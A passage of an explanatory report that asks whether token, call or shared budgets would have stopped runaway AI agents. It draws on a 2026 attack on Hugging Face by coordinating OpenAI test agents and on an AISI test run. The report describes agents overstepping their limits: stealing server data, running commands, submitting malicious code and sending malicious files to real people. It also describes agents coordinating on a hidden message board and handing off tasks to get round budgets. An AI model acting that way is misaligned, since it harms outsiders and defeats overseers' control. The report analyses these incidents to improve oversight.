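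This estimate covers only money. Joe Leon, a researcher quoted in ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access*, warns that someone with a valid key could also read uploaded files and stored data. Copying one confidential file might cost a few cents, which a $60 limit would allow.

A reported $1.6 million bill for a weekend of repeated contract reviews is unverified, so it can't support an estimate of what a budget would have changed. The $15 installation loop that Carbowitz and Kumar described is much smaller, but they reported it themselves.

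### The scale of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But about 1,200 used a shared message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

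The table combines the investigators' timeline with OpenAI's own.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, late | Heavy agent activity takes a shared software store offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| Six hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers |
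| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own command on one of those servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |

These agents normally sent each other no messages, so a counter of messages between them would have shown a problem at the first one. A counter on each agent would have shown much less, because the average participant sent about 58 messages and files in five days, which would hardly stand out in an allowance of 500 calls a day. The unit counted also matters, because the agents split files into pieces before posting them, and the board received about 1.1 million separate entries up to 13 July.

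Each agent had its own token budget. The sizes varied, and OpenAI had the investigators redact them, but some budgets were large enough for several days of work. OpenAI mentions no daily or shared cap in its report.

The alarm on 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs. For example, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board around 26 May.

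Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know what stopped so many agents on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, partly because they saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out at once. An AI model identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of which had stopped by early that day. The attack continued without them for about another day.

### What the agents' own budgets did

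OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join the message board, so a smaller budget for each agent would probably have reduced the number of participants. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and budgets matter most for such agents.

OpenAI might have lost little by setting a tighter limit on hopeless tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of them were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. An agent stuck on one of these was in much the same position as the battery-materials agent with its damaged file, except that it could look for help from hundreds of other agents.

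However, one agent's budget didn't limit work that another could continue. About ten hours after the main board appeared, the agent that had created it met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent passed on its notes because the newcomer could "take over research". The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents, so the project would have continued even if a limit had stopped the first agent after the handover.

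Agents near the end of their budgets also took greater risks because they had less to lose. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin those agents' tasks but would give the group information. A fixed budget for a whole task can have this effect, but a daily budget that lets an agent resume the next morning might not.

### Whether a shared budget would have stopped the attack

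A shared budget would probably have slowed the attack without stopping it, unless someone had investigated each time the budget ran out. This is an estimate because the token counts are secret.

If OpenAI had set the shared budget equal to the sum of the individual budgets, the agents could have carried out the attack without reaching it, since they were using tokens that OpenAI had already allotted to them. A shared budget based on normal use might not have revealed them either. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of the fleet. If each had used twice as many tokens as an ordinary agent, total use would have risen by only 6%, well within a 20% margin.

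A tighter budget would have delayed the agents. They needed about 54 hours from the creation of the main board to obtain internal data from Hugging Face. If a shared daily budget had run out after eight hours of work at full speed and renewed automatically every 24 hours, the same work would have taken about 150 hours. The first success would have moved from 11 July to 15 July. OpenAI's legitimate tests would also have taken about three times as long. The alarm might have come later too, because the agents' later activity inside OpenAI triggered it. By the exposure formula, such slow detection makes the budget important, but a budget that renews automatically only spreads the same exposure over more days.

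The result could have been different if a person had had to approve each renewal. In this example, the first stop would have come at about 07:00 on 9 July, almost two days before the first success against Hugging Face. At least 76 agents had posted to the board by then, and a reviewer who looked at the names of new entries in the shared store would have seen their messages. Reading all of the agents' work would have been impractical. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits over six days to analyse it, mostly by having AI agents read it.

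OpenAI did have an opportunity of this kind before the attack. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared store took it offline, in effect an accidental shared limit. Staff investigated, rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents had set up a new one by the next day. The outage gave staff time to investigate, but they restarted the tests without finding the most important problem. OpenAI's later 30-minute alarm rule addresses the decision to restart more directly than a budget does.

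A budget on the right activity would have revealed more than one on tokens. The relevant part of the rebuilt store held about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and Wijk and colleagues' initial inspection suggests that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. Total activity was therefore about twenty times the ordinary level or more. A daily limit of three times ordinary use would probably have stopped the agents early in the test, though this is uncertain because they may not have created the entries at an even pace. OpenAI would also have needed to know the ordinary level in advance, and the limit would have prevented other agents from installing software they legitimately needed.

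Any of these budgets would also have left the agents' notes and stolen credentials in place. Almost a day after the mass stop on 12 July, the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code. Another group of agents found the message board after 13 July and adopted the methods posted there. To keep a new day's agents from continuing the previous day's attack, an operator would have to clear the shared notes and revoke the credentials before renewing the budget.

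### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

A budget would have been much less likely to reveal an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later that month. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges. In ten attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that the test did not permit. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters.

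The most serious action was an agent's attempt to get malicious code accepted by an open-source project, according to AISI's summary in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Other agents sent malicious files to real people. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says it knows of no real-world harm. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but that figure excludes the time before discovery.

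Runs normally included no forbidden actions, but a count of all calls would probably not have revealed the ones that occurred. If each run takes 500 calls and each forbidden action takes ten, the ten affected runs would average 19 extra calls each, or about 4% of a normal run. Across all 122 runs, the forbidden actions would account for 190 of about 61,000 calls. A limit set 20% above normal use would not have stopped any of these actions.

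A smaller budget could have prevented some actions by ending the runs sooner. If the actions were spread evenly through the runs, halving the budget would have prevented about half of them. It would have prevented more if the agents turned to outsiders only after other approaches had failed. A smaller budget would also have made the test less useful, since AISI wants to know what models can do with plenty of time. The remaining actions could still have been serious, because malicious code accepted into a widely used project can reach everyone who installs it.

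A separate limit on actions that affect outsiders would suit this case better. AISI could have required approval whenever an agent tried to create an account, send a message or submit code to a public project. The first attempt would then have triggered a review, however few calls the agent had made. A limit of zero is effectively a permission rule, and it works only if the software can distinguish a harmless web request from one that changes something. Scientific American reports that some agents left accounts and materials online that later agents could reuse, and a limit on each run would not address that problem either.

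### When limits stop useful work

Limits also interrupt legitimate work, sometimes because of a fault in the product. Most of the evidence is customer complaints about subscriptions, which show that interruptions happen but not how often.

The AI Economy (2026) reported that in spring 2026 some users of Anthropic's Claude asked how to avoid reaching their session limits after only two messages. An Anthropic employee called the problem a top priority, and the company soon released fixes for Claude Code, but complaints continued. The fixes suggest that the software, rather than how people used it, caused at least part of the problem.

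The cause was clearer for Grok Build, xAI's programming agent. In May 2026, xAI reset all users' limits after finding that inefficient caching had made them run out too quickly, according to *xAI Resets Grok Build Beta Usage Limits After Caching Fix*, a post on Basenor's company blog that relays xAI's announcement. Such a fault can have a large effect because agents repeatedly send the same text. In the earlier forty-call example, only 41,000 of the 860,000 tokens were new. If a limit normally ignores cached text, a complete cache failure would make the same work use 21 times as much of the limit.

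Even a meter that works correctly can leave a user without service for days. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a customer paying $200 a month describes using 65% of a weekly allowance for the Grok Bot agent on the first day. The customer then cut back but reached 99% by the end of the third day and faced a wait of several days. An equal split would have allowed about 14% a day. By this estimate, a daily limit would have kept the service available all week but stopped the first day's work less than a quarter of the way through. An allowance that let the customer save unused calls or borrow from the next day would fit uneven work better.

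Other customers had the opposite problem. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a user reports losing $275 in credits to a suspected bug. *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* is a complaint that the agent kept working after the meter reached 100%, at the customer's expense and without a clear warning. These are individual, unconfirmed reports, but they describe a serious weakness in relying on such a meter for safety, because reaching 100% doesn't stop an agent that can continue on another source of money.

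The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was legitimate work that needed far more than a normal limit. OpenAI first allowed Wijk and colleagues 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit in two steps to 400 million. The investigators found this very helpful for analysing so much material quickly. An operator with tight budgets therefore needs a fast way to approve exceptions, or its limits may slow the response to an incident.

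### What published cases leave out

Incidents that a budget stops early rarely become public. The startup's $82,314 bill attracted press interest, but the battery-materials agent reached its limit of 500 calls and left a log of useless requests and a small bill, too little to interest a newspaper.

Published cases therefore can't show how well daily limits work, even if none involves an operator who set one. Suppose 10,000 operators run agents, 1,000 of them set daily limits, and one operator in a hundred has a runaway agent. If the limits always work, 90 operators without limits receive large bills. If one large bill in ten becomes public, there are about nine reports, none from an operator with a limit. If the limits never work, there are 100 large bills and about ten reports, on average one of them from an operator with a limit. But about a third of the time, none of the ten would come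 from such an operator, just by chance, so someone who saw only the reports could hardly tell whether the limits worked.

Some serious incidents get more attention than others. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Hugging Face disclosed the attack it suffered five days before OpenAI did, but when an agent only wastes its operator's money, nobody else has a reason to report it.

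Even a detailed report may leave out the facts needed to judge a budget. OpenAI had the sizes of the agents' budgets redacted, and the outside investigation did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official starting date but say that almost all the records they reviewed were from 7 July or later. They also acknowledge that some of their editing and redaction decisions were affected by a concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

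AISI's report is more useful in one respect, because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took forbidden actions in 8% of runs. But this rate comes from a few days of testing with safety filters disabled, and Mythos 5 took most of the forbidden actions. The rate also doesn't show how often the same agents would have misbehaved with a smaller budget.

Operators could provide the missing evidence by recording each time a budget stops an agent and whether the agent was doing useful work, repeating itself or breaking a rule. They would also have to publish how many agents they ran and under what limits. Readers could then tell whether a budget mostly interrupted useful work or mostly stopped loops and rule violations.
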